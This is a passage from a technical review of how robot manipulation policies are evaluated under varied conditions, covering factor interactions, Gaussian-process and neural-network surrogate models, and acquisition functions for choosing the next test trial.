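Lowering the table reduced the score by 0.63 points with the camera at the back, and moving the camera reduced it by 0.23 with the table at the higher setting. If these effects added up, the policy would score 3.20 with both changes, but it scored 1.00. The averages cover 218 configurations, about 54 for each combination of table height and camera position, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. The additive finding concerned averages over unseen values, and it evidently doesn't extend to every combination of familiar ones.

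### When a second change seems to cost nothing

Xie and colleagues found support for the worst-factor rule in Factor World, their simulator. They tested all 21 pairs of seven factors and compared success under both changes, $P_{A+B}$, with success under the harder one:

$$\frac{P_{A+B} - \min(P_A, P_B)}{\min(P_A, P_B)}.$$

For 16 pairs, this was between −6% and 6%. Two pairs, lighting with distractor objects and object texture with distractor objects, were easier than the harder of their two factors alone. Xie and colleagues conclude that researchers can study factors one at a time.

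But a result within 6% of the success rate under the harder factor alone can also fit the other rules. If the baseline is 90%, the harder factor lowers success to 60% and the easier one lowers it by 3 points, the additive rule predicts 57%, which is only 5% below 60%. The result is most informative for pairs in which both factors substantially lower success.

On the physical robot, the success rate was 52.8% with a new table texture, 55.6% with a new texture and background, and 50.0% with a new texture and distractors. For texture and distractors, the additive rule predicts 41.7% and the multiplicative rule 46.4%. The percentages are consistent with 36 trials per condition. With that many trials, the 95% interval around 50.0% would run from about 33% to 67%, which includes the predictions of all three rules.

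The worst-factor rule fails in *LIBERO-Plus*, where every pair of factors was at least 9 points worse than the harder factor alone, and object layout with sensor noise was 27 points worse. The policies are very different in the two studies. Xie and colleagues trained small networks from scratch in simulation, while OpenVLA-OFT is a large pretrained model. The perturbations in *LIBERO-Plus* are also often more severe.

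### Equal averages can hide different failures

Even if a rule predicts the average correctly, it may be wrong about which conditions the policy can handle. Sawada and Kasahara (2026), in *Beyond Single-Axis Testing*, checked this by following individual starting states. They tested six policies with changes to the camera, lighting, starting pose, image quality, execution of the robot's movements and wording of the instruction. For each of 400 combinations of starting state and perturbation values, they ran one trial per change and one with all six changes together, and they repeated this at three levels of severity. At the mildest level, a camera shift made entirely by swinging the camera around the scene would be about 7°.

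This design separates three quantities:

- $S_{\text{indep}}$ is the product of the six single-change success rates.
- $S_{\text{conj}}$ is the share of cases in which the policy succeeds under every single change.
- $S_{\text{sim}}$ is the success rate with all six changes at once.

The error of the simple product then splits into two parts:

$$S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{indep}} = (S_{\text{conj}} - S_{\text{indep}}) + (S_{\text{sim}} - S_{\text{conj}}).$$

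The first part shows whether the separate changes tend to cause failures in the same cases. The second compares two unexpected outcomes. In an emergent failure, the policy succeeds under each change alone but fails when they occur together. In a compensated success, it fails under at least one change alone but succeeds when all six occur together.

These surprises can cancel out. In one condition, 29.0% of cases had one surprise or the other, but the difference between the two rates was not statistically significant. The highest share of cases with a surprise in any condition was 34.5%. At the mildest severity, three quarters of the cases that the policy VLA-JEPA failed under all six changes together were ones it had passed under each change separately. A developer who collected demonstrations only where single-change tests failed would have missed most of these failures.

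Chance may explain some of these surprises in policies that act partly at random. A policy with a 90% chance of success in every trial, whatever the condition, would pass all six single tests only 53% of the time. About 42% of cases would then look like compensated successes. Sawada and Kasahara ran the random policies again, got similar rates, and concluded that randomness doesn't explain the pattern. But chance would also produce similar rates each time. It would be better evidence if the same cases produced the surprises on every run.

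$S_{\text{indep}}$ can also predict too low a success rate, because it counts the failures that happen without any change once for each factor. If a policy succeeds 95% of the time and none of the six changes affects it, the product is $0.95^6 \approx 74\%$ instead of 95%. The multiplicative rule avoids this by dividing each single-change success rate by the baseline rate, multiplying these ratios together, and then multiplying by the baseline once.

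### More than two changes

Performance can become very poor when many factors change at once. *VLA-GAUGE* (Xiao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 VLAs in simulation under three selected combinations of perturbations. The average robustness score fell from 16.5 to 2.9 as the combinations went from one category of perturbation to three. All three rules allow a steep fall like this, and scores so close to zero make it hard to tell which rule fits best. *Colosseum V2* (2026), another simulated benchmark, includes a condition that applies all its perturbations at once. This is a useful stress test, but a failure doesn't reveal which combination of perturbations caused it.

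Xiao and colleagues also fine-tuned π0.5 on data with one combination of perturbations. Its robustness score on new scenarios with that combination rose by 31.8 points, compared with 10.9 points after fine-tuning on the single-factor data from *LIBERO-Plus*, even though the combined data had fewer successful demonstrations. Part of the advantage probably comes from training on the same kind of combination as the test. Still, the result suggests that a policy trained on each change separately may not cope with all of them together.

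### Can a policy combine what it learned separately?

Like evaluators, developers can't cover every combination, in their case when recording demonstrations. With $N$ factors and $k$ values each, there are $k^N$ combinations, but covering each value at least once takes only about $kN$ changes to the scene. In *Efficient Data Collection for Robotic Manipulation via Compositional Generalization*, Gao, Xie and colleagues (2024) asked when it is enough to cover each value without covering every combination.

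They compared several ways of choosing which combinations to record. With four forks (A to D) and four table heights (1 to 4), for example, the "L" strategy records every fork at height 1 and every height with fork A. "Stair" changes one factor at a time but keeps the earlier changes: A1, B1, B2, C2, C3, D3, D4. Both cover all eight values with seven of the 16 combinations, but Stair's combinations are more varied.

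In simulation with two factors, 20 changes to the scene were enough for both strategies to nearly match the results of covering all 100 combinations. With five factors, only Stair clearly beat choosing combinations at random.

The team varied five factors, with four values each, in a task where a physical robot arm had to put a fork in a container. They recorded 160 demonstrations with the L strategy and tested pairs of values that the policy had seen only separately. The policy succeeded in 59 of 90 trials when its training also included the Bridge V2 dataset, and in 28 of 90 without it. A policy trained on Bridge V2 and demonstrations from a single base configuration succeeded in 22 of 90. In two new kitchens, where several factors differed at once, the Stair strategy led to 31 successes in 40 trials and L to 24.

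The weakest pair was object position and table height, with 2 successes in 9. Gao and colleagues suggest that factors which change the required motion are harder to combine than factors which change only the appearance. That is plausible for this pair, since a new position at a new height needs a grasp that no demonstration contains, but their totals don't show a general difference. Pairs that included table texture, the only purely visual factor, succeeded in 23 of 36 trials (64%), while pairs of physical factors succeeded in 36 of 54 (67%). Fork type made a larger difference: pairs that included it succeeded in 32 of 36 trials, and all others in 27 of 54. The forks were similar, so switching between them may have changed little.

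These results also don't measure interactions as the three rules define them. The policy may have failed at new positions and heights because one of those changes was already hard on its own. Checking this requires the same policy's success rates when only one factor changes.

### How demonstrations of one factor affect the others

Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, measure a related effect: how much additional demonstrations of one factor improve performance when several factors vary at once. For each factor $i$, they remove all demonstrations that vary it, add them back in stages, and train and test a policy at each stage. They then fit the curve

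$$\hat\Phi_i(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m_i)^b, \qquad a > 0,\ b < 0,$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations of factor $i$ and $m_i$ is the number of all the others. The curve predicts how much further demonstrations would help. Because the tests vary several factors, it includes any benefit that, say, demonstrations with new lighting have for a moved camera.

The team can also fit one curve to a pair of factors. Covering every pair of $N$ factors takes $N(N-1)/2$ curves, while sorting the factors into fixed pairs takes about $N/2$. In three simulated tasks with 100 extra demonstrations, the average success rate was 56% with single-factor curves, 65% with curves for all pairs, and 64% with curves for fixed pairs. Dividing the demonstrations equally among the factors led to 50%.

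This isn't clear evidence of interactions, because each demonstration still varied only one factor. Zha and colleagues attribute the weakness of single-factor curves to the small range of dataset sizes used to fit each one, and a pair of factors provides a wider range. On physical robots, their method raised success by up to 26% over other ways of choosing demonstrations, but the size of that gain is uncertain because each policy had only about 15 trials.

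### Why interactions are hard to measure on robots

Detecting an interaction takes far more trials than detecting a large single-factor drop, because the estimate combines the errors of four success rates. With $n$ independent trials per condition, its standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{a,b} s_{ab}(1-s_{ab})}.$$

In the example with rates of 95%, 60% and 75%, the additive and multiplicative predictions differ by about 7 points. For that difference to be twice the standard error, each condition needs more than 500 trials, or over 2,000 across the four conditions for one pair of factors. This is feasible in a simulator but hardly ever on a physical robot. Using the same starting states in all four conditions can reduce the number of trials needed if the outcomes are correlated.

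A much smaller test can still reveal a collapse like the one at the low table with the camera on the right. An evaluator with a few dozen trials could focus on combinations of factors where each substantially reduces performance on its own, or where the factors jointly determine the motion, as object position and table height do. For the remaining combinations, the additive prediction is a reasonable starting point when the individual drops are moderate, though it shouldn't be treated as a measurement. A surrogate model can also learn some interactions from trials spread across the whole factor space.

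## How can results at tested conditions predict results at untested ones?

If a robot can pick up a cup at one spot on the table, it can probably also pick it up 2 centimetres away. A surrogate model similarly assumes that nearby configurations give similar scores. The evaluator fits the model to the trials run so far, and the model then predicts a score, with an uncertainty, for every configuration, tested or not. Unlike the additive rule, it doesn't need a base configuration, so it can use trials scattered across the whole factor space.

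### Gaussian processes

The standard choice is a Gaussian process (GP), which has a prior mean and a kernel. The prior mean $m$ is the score to expect where no trial is close enough to inform the prediction. The kernel $k(x, x')$ specifies how strongly the scores at two configurations should vary together. It is largest when the configurations are identical and falls towards zero as they move apart.

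A GP treats the scores at any set of configurations as jointly normally distributed, with mean $m$ and covariances given by the kernel. Each trial measures $f(x)$ plus random noise with variance $\sigma_n^2$. After $t$ trials, let $\mathbf{y}$ be the list of scores, $\mathbf{K}$ the table of kernel values between every two tested configurations, and $\mathbf{k}(x)$ the kernel values between a new configuration $x$ and each tested one. *Gaussian Process Regression*, a chapter of Gramacy's textbook *Surrogates*, derives the prediction from the usual rule for conditioning a normal distribution:

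$$\mu(x) = m + \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}(\mathbf{y} - m),$$

$$\sigma^2(x) = k(x,x) - \mathbf{k}(x)^\top(\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I})^{-1}\mathbf{k}(x).$$

The predicted score is the prior mean, adjusted up or down according to how far each observed score was from that mean. Trials close to $x$ generally get more weight. The inverse matrix keeps neighbouring trials from counting as independent evidence.

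The second formula doesn't include the scores $\mathbf{y}$, so for a fixed kernel, the evaluator can calculate before running a trial how much it would reduce the uncertainty. Several acquisition functions rely on this. But a surprising failure doesn't make predictions for nearby conditions any less certain until the evaluator refits the kernel.

### A prediction by hand

Take a single factor, the position of a block along a table from 0 to 1, and a task with a maximum score of 2. The policy scored 2 at position 0.2 and 0 at position 0.8. Let the prior mean be 1, the kernel $\exp(-(\text{distance}/0.3)^2)$ and the noise variance 0.1. The prediction at 0.3 then takes four steps:

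1. The tested positions are 0.6 apart, so their kernel value is $e^{-4} \approx 0.018$. The matrix $\mathbf{K} + \sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}$ has 1.1 on the diagonal and 0.018 elsewhere.
2. The scores differ from the prior mean by +1 and −1. Multiplying these by the inverse matrix gives 0.924 and −0.924.
3. Position 0.3 is 0.1 from the success and 0.5 from the failure, which gives kernel values of 0.895 and 0.062.
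4. The predicted score is $1 + 0.924 \times 0.895 - 0.924 \times 0.062 \approx 1.77$. The variance is $1 - 0.730 = 0.270$, so the standard deviation is 0.52.

The table repeats the calculation for other positions, and for a kernel with 0.6 in place of 0.3.

| Position | Prediction with 0.3 in the kernel | Prediction with 0.6 in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 (tested) | 1.91 ± 0.30 | 1.86 ± 0.30 |
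| 0.3 | 1.77 ± 0.52 | 1.65 ± 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1.00 ± 0.87 | 1.00 ± 0.42 |
| 1.5 (outside the tested range) | 1.00 ± 1.00 | 0.66 ± 0.97 |

At 0.2, the model predicts slightly less than the observed 2 because one noisy trial might have been lucky. At 0.5, the success and the failure are equally far away, so their effects cancel out. The uncertainties are for the average score $f(x)$. A single new trial also has its own noise, so its predicted score at 0.3 is 1.77 ± 0.61.

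Both columns use the same two trials, but the uncertainty at 0.5 is less than half as large in the second. All of that reduction comes from the evaluator's assumption about how quickly performance changes. Duvenaud writes in *The Kernel Cookbook* that the kernel determines almost all of a GP's ability to generalise.

### A length scale for each factor

The 0.3 in the kernel is its length scale, usually written $\ell$. At a distance of one length scale, the kernel value has dropped to 37% of its maximum, and at two it is about 2%. Liao and colleagues give each factor its own length scale:

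$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\sum_{i=1}^{d}\frac{(x_i - x_i')^2}{\ell_i^2}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2$ sets how widely scores vary overall. A short length scale means that performance changes quickly along that factor. It is in the factor's own units, so comparing a length scale in inches of table height with one in feet of camera movement raises the same problem as comparing losses per inch. Some authors also put a 2 in the denominator, which changes the meaning of $\ell$.

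A long length scale is harder to interpret, because the factor may have no effect or a straight-line one. According to mogp-emulator's *Procedure*, part of a software manual, a very large length scale effectively removes the factor from the model, so length scales can show which factors are relevant. *Gaussian Process Regression* fits a GP to 200 noisy values of an artificial function with seven inputs, two of which have no effect. Those two inputs got very long length scales, but so did an input with a straight-line effect. Giving each input its own length scale still reduced the typical prediction error from 1.11 to 0.65. Before concluding that a factor doesn't matter, an evaluator should plot the predicted score against it.

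Software usually chooses the length scales that make the observed scores most probable, by maximising

$$\log p(\mathbf{y}) = -\tfrac12(\mathbf{y}-m)^\top\mathbf{C}^{-1}(\mathbf{y}-m) - \tfrac12\log|\mathbf{C}| - \tfrac{t}{2}\log 2\pi, \qquad \mathbf{C} = \mathbf{K}+\sigma_n^2\mathbf{I}.$$

The first term rewards a close fit and the second penalises models flexible enough to fit anything. With few trials, the choice of settings can be nearly arbitrary. The two trials in the example are only about 1.5 times as probable with a length scale of 0.3 as with 0.6. They are slightly more probable again with a length scale close to zero, where a trial doesn't help predict results at nearby conditions. Liao and colleagues also tried a fully Bayesian GP, which averages over 128 plausible settings instead of using the single best one.

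### What a GP assumes about combinations

Because the kernel adds the squared distances inside an exponential, the overall similarity of two configurations is the product of their similarities on each factor. Two configurations therefore count as similar only if they are close on every factor. This lets a GP learn an interaction between factors if some trials were run in conditions where the interaction occurs.

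Without such trials, it can badly miss one. Suppose a GP with a prior mean of 3 had just three of π0's four averages from the pot task, without noise: 4.06 for the higher table with the camera at the back, 3.43 with only the table lowered, and 3.83 with only the camera moved. If $\rho_c$ and $\rho_h$ are the similarities between the two camera positions and between the two heights, its prediction for both changes together is

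$$3 + 0.43\,\rho_c + 0.83\,\rho_h - 1.06\,\rho_c\,\rho_h.$$

This prediction lies between 3.00 and 3.83 for any length scales, and it approaches the additive prediction of 3.20 when both similarities are close to 1. The actual average was 1.00, so no choice of length scales could have corrected the prediction. A few trials with the low table and the camera on the right would have corrected it.

### Neural networks as surrogates

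A GP's prediction at any point is a bell curve around one score. Robot scores often have two peaks instead, because the policy either fails early or gets most of the way. Anwar, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Evaluation of Multi-Task Robot Policies With Active Experiment Selection*, therefore used a mixture density network. This is a neural network that outputs several bell curves and a weight $w_j$ for each:

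$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_{j=1}^{M} w_j(x)\,\mathcal{N}\bigl(y \mid \mu_j(x), \sigma_j^2(x)\bigr).$$

With $M = 2$, the network can predict a 60% chance of a score near 2 and a 40% chance of one near 0. The average is 1.2, a score the policy might never get.

A single network's prediction doesn't indicate how reliable it is. Anwar and colleagues addressed this with Monte Carlo dropout, which repeats the prediction several times, each time with a random selection of the network's units switched off. A deep ensemble instead uses several networks that start from different random weights and train on the same trials. Their predictions should be similar for conditions close to many trials and tend to differ for conditions far from any trial.

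If $S$ networks or dropout passes predict means $\mu_s$ and variances $\sigma_s^2$, and $\hat\mu$ is the average of the means, the total variance is

$$\hat\sigma^2 = \frac1S\sum_s \sigma_s^2 + \frac1S\sum_s(\mu_s - \hat\mu)^2.$$

The first term is the randomness the networks predict in the trial itself, called aleatoric uncertainty. The second is the disagreement between the networks, called epistemic uncertainty, which more trials reduce. For example, four networks that predict 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8, each ± 0.1, have an average of 1.0 and a total standard deviation of 0.76. So do four networks that all predict 1.0 ± 0.76. In the first case, a few trials nearby should resolve the disagreement. In the second, the policy's results vary from run to run, and more trials would only measure that variation more precisely.

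How random the outcomes look also depends on which factors the evaluator records. If difficulty depends on the direction a pen points but the evaluator logs only its position, the outcomes at each position will look random. Recording the orientation would make much of that variation predictable.

Neural networks have far more parameters to fit than a GP. Each network used by Liao and colleagues had four hidden layers of 32 units, which meant fitting more than 3,000 weights to at most 100 trials. Anwar and colleagues report that ensembles overfitted early in an evaluation, when there was little data, whereas Liao and colleagues found a deep ensemble the best surrogate overall. This may be because Liao and colleagues began with 30 random configurations, while Anwar and colleagues began with three trials of each policy on a single task.

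### Scoring the predictions

To check a surrogate, the evaluator compares its predictions with trials that it wasn't fitted to. With few trials to spare, one option is to leave out one at a time, refit the model and predict the missing score. The most common measure is the root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$\text{RMSE} = \sqrt{\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\bigl(y_i - \mu(x_i)\bigr)^2}.$$

The root-mean-square error (RMSE) has the same units as the score and gives extra weight to large errors. However, an average over the whole space can hide a region where the policy fails. If a policy always scores 0 in 5% of configurations and 2 in the rest, on a scale from 0 to 2, a surrogate that predicts 2 everywhere has an RMSE of only 0.45. Calculating the RMSE separately for each part of the space would reveal the problem.

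RMSE also ignores the stated uncertainty. The log-likelihood takes it into account by measuring how probable each observed score was under the prediction. For a bell curve with standard deviation $\sigma$, which here includes the noise of a single trial, it is

$$-\tfrac12\log(2\pi\sigma^2) - \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2}.$$

Log-likelihood, where higher is better, measures a surrogate's error bars as well as its average prediction. Suppose one surrogate predicts 1.0 ± 0.2 and another predicts 1.0 ± 1.0. If the trial scores 0, both are wrong by one point, but the first gets a log-likelihood of −11.8 and the second −1.4. If the trial scores 1.1, the first does better, at 0.6 against −0.9. *Gaussian Process Regression* illustrates overconfidence with a sine wave of height 5 and a GP whose prior is set for a height of about 2. The GP's average prediction is almost perfect, but its error bars are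 too narrow and miss the true curve at the edges.

Calibration is a more direct check of the uncertainty. If the errors are normally distributed, about 68% of trials should fall within one standard deviation of the prediction. Where the predicted success rate is 80%, about 80% of trials should succeed. But a model can be perfectly calibrated without showing where the policy fails, for example by predicting the policy's overall success rate everywhere.

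In the study by Liao and colleagues, the RMSE of every method levelled off above zero. They suggest that inconsistent scoring and randomness in the policy may be part of the reason, and note that the GP's error fell faster when they set a minimum noise variance of 0.1. But a noise term can also reduce a smooth model's error when scores jump suddenly, so the faster fall doesn't establish that the scores were noisy. They had also seen the policy behave consistently when they repeated a configuration. Repeating a few dozen configurations and scoring the repeats separately would show how much of the error comes from noise.

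### Sharp edges between success and failure

Performance can change abruptly. In RoboLab, π0.5 handled objects up to 20 centimetres from their usual place but got much worse between 20 and 30 centimetres. If the policy in the worked example scores 2 at every position up to 0.7 and 0 beyond it, the GP's prediction of 1.00 at position 0.5 is one point too low. No trial at any position would score the 1 that the GP predicts.

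More trials help to locate the edge, but the kernel still uses the same length scale everywhere. A length scale short enough to fit a sudden drop makes each trial less informative in the large areas where results don't change. Park (2022) argues that ordinary GPs are inappropriate for such cases because they assume that neighbouring points on opposite sides of a jump are highly correlated, when their results are unrelated.

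Statisticians have developed several ways to model sharp jumps, mostly for computer models of physical systems. *Modular Jump Gaussian Processes* (2025) reviews methods that divide the input space into separate regions, which can work if the edges are straight, and methods that stretch the space smoothly, which would struggle with a true jump. Park's "jump GP" is designed for functions that are smooth except at jumps. *Emulating computer models with step-discontinuous outputs using Gaussian processes* reports that the neural network kernel and the Gibbs kernel capture sharp jumps better than standard kernels. For a robot, a mixture density network may be simpler, because near an edge it can predict "either 0 or 2" instead of 1.

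### Factors without a natural distance

The kernel requires a distance between any two values of a factor. This distance is easy to define for table height, but harder for camera labels such as "back", "right" and "back-right". If the evaluator codes these as 0, 1 and 2, the model will place "right" between the other two, although the back-right camera is the one in the middle. Treating all three labels as equally far apart avoids this mistake but discards what the evaluator knows about the camera positions. Liao and colleagues don't say which coding they used.

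The better solution is to record the camera's position. *Viewpoint-Agnostic Manipulation Policies with Strategic Vantage Selection* (2025) fits a GP over three-dimensional camera positions, though it predicts how useful each viewpoint would be for fine-tuning rather than how the policy performs from it. Angles are better entered as their sine and cosine, because 359° and 1° are almost the same direction but far apart as numbers.

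Anwar and colleagues represented instructions with language embeddings, which are lists of numbers that a language model produces so that similar sentences get similar lists. The raw embeddings depended too much on nouns, so instructions that named the same object but different actions had similar embeddings. The team therefore computed each task's embedding with a weight of 0.8 on its verbs and 0.2 on the full instruction, then added a little noise to separate tasks that were too close.

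Anwar and colleagues tested this on existing sets of results, each covering 29 to 81 tasks and 4 to 11 policies. Predictions were better with language embeddings than with random ones, which made a result on one task almost useless for predicting another. The benefit was clearest in a set of tasks that differed mainly in the objects involved. Embeddings fitted to the results did better still, and Anwar and colleagues suggest that the first camera image may contain the information that language embeddings lack. Some of the gap between fitted and language embeddings is unavoidable, however, because the fitted ones were scored on outcomes that had already been used to fit them.

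### When trials only succeed or fail

The textbook chapter *Gaussian Processes* explains that the GP formulas are exact only if the noise follows a bell curve. The noise in success-or-failure results doesn't follow one. A single trial with success rate $p$ has a variance of $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 at 50% and close to zero at 1% or 99%, whereas the standard GP assumes the same noise everywhere. The standard GP can also predict success rates below 0% or above 100%.

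Williams's *Model Selection for Gaussian Processes* describes the usual way to adapt a GP to pass-or-fail results. The GP models a hidden quantity that can take any value, and a response function such as the logistic function, $1/(1+e^{-z})$, converts it into a success rate. For example, a hidden value of $2 \pm 1$ becomes a success rate of 88% with a range from 73% to 95%. The update after each trial then has no exact formula, so the software approximates it. The change is simpler for a neural network. Anwar and colleagues had theirs output a single success probability. Even with these changes, a pass-or-fail evaluation generally needs more trials than a graded one to produce an equally good map.

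### Many factors and few trials

Distances between trials grow as the evaluator adds factors. If every factor runs from 0 to 1, the squared difference between two random values of a factor averages 1/6. With a length scale of 0.3 for each factor, the kernel value at a typical distance is about 16% for one factor, 0.4% for three and 0.0002% for seven. With seven factors, the result of one random trial would therefore be almost no use for predicting the result of another.

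Prediction is easier if only two or three of the factors matter, since the others can have long length scales. But the model has to learn which factors matter using the same few trials. *Gaussian Process Regression* notes that it can be hard to tell a quickly changing function from a slowly changing one with a lot of noise, and seven unknown length scales make that harder.

*ROBOGATE* (2026), a method for finding where a robot policy starts to fail, notes that Gaussian processes need approximations to handle eight or more factors. These approximations save computing time, which is seldom the bottleneck with 100 robot trials, but they can't make up for missing data. An evaluator with a small budget may get a more useful map by varying three or four factors thoroughly than by varying ten.

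### Unseen conditions, unexplored ranges and missing factors

A surrogate can predict a policy's performance in conditions absent from the policy's training data. Liao and colleagues fitted their surrogate only to trial results, including results at a table height of 2 inches, which was not in that training data. The policy's demonstrations would have been a poor substitute for trial results because demonstrations typically show only successes.

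This works because the evaluator samples the unseen conditions. If the evaluator ran trials only at heights of 1 and 3 inches, a GP would estimate the score at 2 inches from those results. That estimate could be too high if the policy did badly at 2 inches for lack of demonstrations, because the GP's data doesn't show which heights the demonstrations covered.

Outside the tested range, a GP's prediction returns to the prior. In the worked example with a length scale of 0.3, position 1.5 gets a score of 1.00 ± 1.00, which is what the evaluator assumed before the first trial. On a colour-coded map, such a point looks the same as one where the policy actually scores 1, so the map should mark areas where the uncertainty has hardly fallen. Neural networks don't reliably return to a known value, and all members of an ensemble may agree on a wrong prediction.

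A surrogate has no basis for predicting the effect of a factor that nobody varied. If every trial took place under the same lamp, lighting isn't an input to the model, so the model would give the same predictions and error bars for a dark room. Adding lighting as an input wouldn't help, because trials under one lamp fit equally well with any length scale for lighting. No surrogate fitted to the earlier trials could have predicted that the shirt-folding policy would stop working after the lab reorganisation.

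### Predicting from images and the policy's own features

Images might solve some of these problems, because a photograph of the starting scene shows the lighting, clutter and viewpoint whether or not the evaluator has listed them as factors. Liao and colleagues suggest training a small network to predict the score, built on top of the part of the policy that processes images and instructions.

There is some evidence that these features contain the necessary information. In *What Frozen VLAs Already Know About Success*, Zhang, Nie and colleagues (2026) trained simple linear models on the internal features of OpenVLA and π0.5 to predict whether recorded attempts at LIBERO-Goal tasks succeeded. These predictions were substantially better than ones based on the task's identity, the robot's joint positions or the progress so far. Features from DINOv2 and CLIP, two general image models that have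 never controlled a robot, also predicted the outcome, so the useful information may come largely from the image rather than anything specific to the policy.

Most of this work predicts failure during a trial. *SAFE* (2025) computes a failure score from a VLA's features at each step and stops the robot or calls a person when the score crosses a threshold. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (Rogers, Lin and Brown, 2026) predicts failures from OpenVLA's features before the robot reaches a state it can't recover from. Warnings during a trial are useful for safety, but an evaluator who wants to estimate results at untested conditions needs a prediction before the robot moves.

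*Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) suggests a connection between the two. It trains a model on a policy's successes and failures to estimate, at every step, the probability that the trial will succeed given the task description and recent images. At the first step, this probability is an estimate of $f(x)$, with an image as input instead of the list of factors. *StageCraft* (2026) already makes predictions before the policy starts. It gives a vision-language model a record of past trials and their outcomes, and the model judges whether something in the new scene should be moved first.

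Zha and colleagues measured how similar a policy's features are for its training images and for images from the target conditions, which requires no trial outcomes. They used this similarity in place of the success rate when deciding which demonstrations to collect. A surrogate could also use it to identify conditions that are unfamiliar to the policy, which it can't do from a list of factor values alone. But an unfamiliar scene isn't always difficult, so the evaluator would still need trials to learn how similarity relates to success.

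To predict a result from a photograph, someone first has to arrange the scene, which on a short task can take as long as the trial itself. Producing the image with software saves much more time. *Predictive Red Teaming* (2025) does this to predict a policy's success rate under altered conditions before anyone tests them on the robot.

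## Which condition should be tested next, and how many trials does that save?

An evaluator can use a surrogate model's uncertainty to choose the next trial. When Liao and colleagues did this, they typically saved 20 to 40 trials out of 100 compared with choosing at random. They didn't count the time an operator would spend moving the camera and the table, so the saving in working time could be much smaller or disappear.

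### The active testing loop

Their procedure has five steps:

1. Run the policy at 30 configurations drawn at random and score each trial.
2. Fit the surrogate to all the scores so far.
3. Use an acquisition function to rate every configuration that has had no trial.
4. Run the policy at the configuration with the highest rating.
5. Add the result to the data and return to step 2, until the budget of 100 trials runs out.

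At the end, the evaluator has 100 results and a predicted score for every configuration in the factor space.

The first trials are chosen at random because a surrogate fitted to only a handful of trials doesn't yet show which factors matter, so its uncertainty is a poor guide. But this random start uses 30% of the budget. Hvarfner, Eriksson and colleagues (2025), in *Informed Initialization for Bayesian Optimization and Active Learning*, argue that random or evenly spread points are not necessarily the most informative, because a good start should also reveal the length scales. Their method, HIPE, chooses the first batch by combining two acquisition functions, BALD and EPIG, which are explained below. It produced more accurate surrogates than the usual starts on artificial functions and practical optimisation problems. Liao and colleagues used a random start.

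### Four acquisition functions

The simplest acquisition function is the posterior standard deviation (PSD). The evaluator tests the configuration with the most uncertain prediction,

$$\alpha_{\text{PSD}}(x) = \sigma_t(x),$$

where $t$ is the number of trials so far. This ignores how much the trial would reveal about other configurations. A corner of the table may be very uncertain but have few neighbours.

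The negative integrated posterior variance (NIPV) takes the neighbours into account. It is highest for the trial that would leave the least uncertainty across the whole factor space:

$$\alpha_{\text{NIPV}}(x) = -\frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x' \in \mathcal{X}} \sigma^2_{t+1}(x' \mid x).$$

Here $\sigma^2_{t+1}(x' \mid x)$ is the variance that would remain at $x'$ after a trial at $x$. For a Gaussian process (GP) with a fixed kernel, it is

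$$\sigma^2_{t+1}(x' \mid x) = \sigma^2_t(x') - \frac{c_t(x,x')^2}{\sigma^2_t(x) + \sigma_n^2},$$

where $c_t(x,x')$ is the covariance between the scores at the two configurations, given the trials so far. The evaluator can calculate this before running the trial.

*Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning* (2011) introduced Bayesian active learning by disagreement (BALD). It measures how much a trial would reveal about the surrogate's parameters $\omega$, such as the weights of a neural network:

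$$\alpha_{\text{BALD}}(x) = H[y \mid x, \mathcal{D}_t] - \mathbb{E}_{\omega}\bigl[H[y \mid x, \omega]\bigr].$$

Here $\mathcal{D}_t$ is the data so far, and $H$ is entropy, which is larger when a prediction is more spread out. The first term is the surrogate's total uncertainty, and the second is the average uncertainty that would remain if we knew its parameters. The difference is large where each plausible setting of the parameters gives a confident prediction but those predictions differ.

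In the earlier example, where four networks predict 0.2, 0.3, 1.7 and 1.8, each ± 0.1, BALD is about 0.8 nats (a nat is a unit of information, and the result of a fair coin toss carries 0.69). If all four networks predict 1.0 ± 0.76, BALD is zero, because no result could show that one network is better than another. The total standard deviation is 0.76 in both cases, so an evaluator who used PSD would rate the two conditions equally and might spend trials on outcomes that are just random.

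The fourth function is the expected predictive information gain (EPIG), from Bickford Smith, Kirsch and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Oriented Bayesian Active Learning*. It measures information about predictions instead of parameters:

$$\alpha_{\text{EPIG}}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x_*}\Bigl[H[y_* \mid x_*, \mathcal{D}_t] - \mathbb{E}_{y}\bigl[H[y_* \mid x_*, x, y, \mathcal{D}_t]\bigr]\Bigr].$$

Here $x_*$ is a configuration drawn at random from the conditions the evaluator cares about, and $y_*$ is the score for that configuration. A trial has a high EPIG if its result would make scores across those conditions more certain.

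In an extreme example from Bickford Smith and colleagues, we only need predictions between 0 and 1 but run trials at positions $M, 2M, \dots, M^2$ for some large number $M$. Each trial gives about 0.35 nats of information about the unknown function, so the total grows without limit as $M$ increases, but almost none of it concerns the interval from 0 to 1. In their experiments, BALD did worse as the pool of candidates grew and included more obscure ones, and it can do worse than random choice.

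### How the choices differ

The one-factor example from the previous section shows how the four functions can lead to different trials. The policy scored 2 with the block at position 0.2 and 0 with the block at 0.8, and the GP has a length scale of 0.3. The table now runs from 0 to 1.5 in steps of 0.1, and all 16 positions are equally important.

| Next trial at | PSD | Fall in average variance (NIPV) | Average information about other scores (EPIG) |
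|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.871 | 0.122 | 0.146 nats |
| 1.2 | 0.987 | 0.194 | **0.160 nats** |
| 1.3 | 0.998 | **0.199** | 0.156 nats |
| 1.5 | **1.000** | 0.135 | 0.106 nats |

PSD is highest at the edge of the table, where the existing trials provide the least information. NIPV is highest slightly further in, at 1.3, because a trial there improves predictions on both sides. EPIG is highest at 1.2. It measures proportional reductions in uncertainty, so it gives more weight to improving predictions that are already fairly good, such as those around 1.0.

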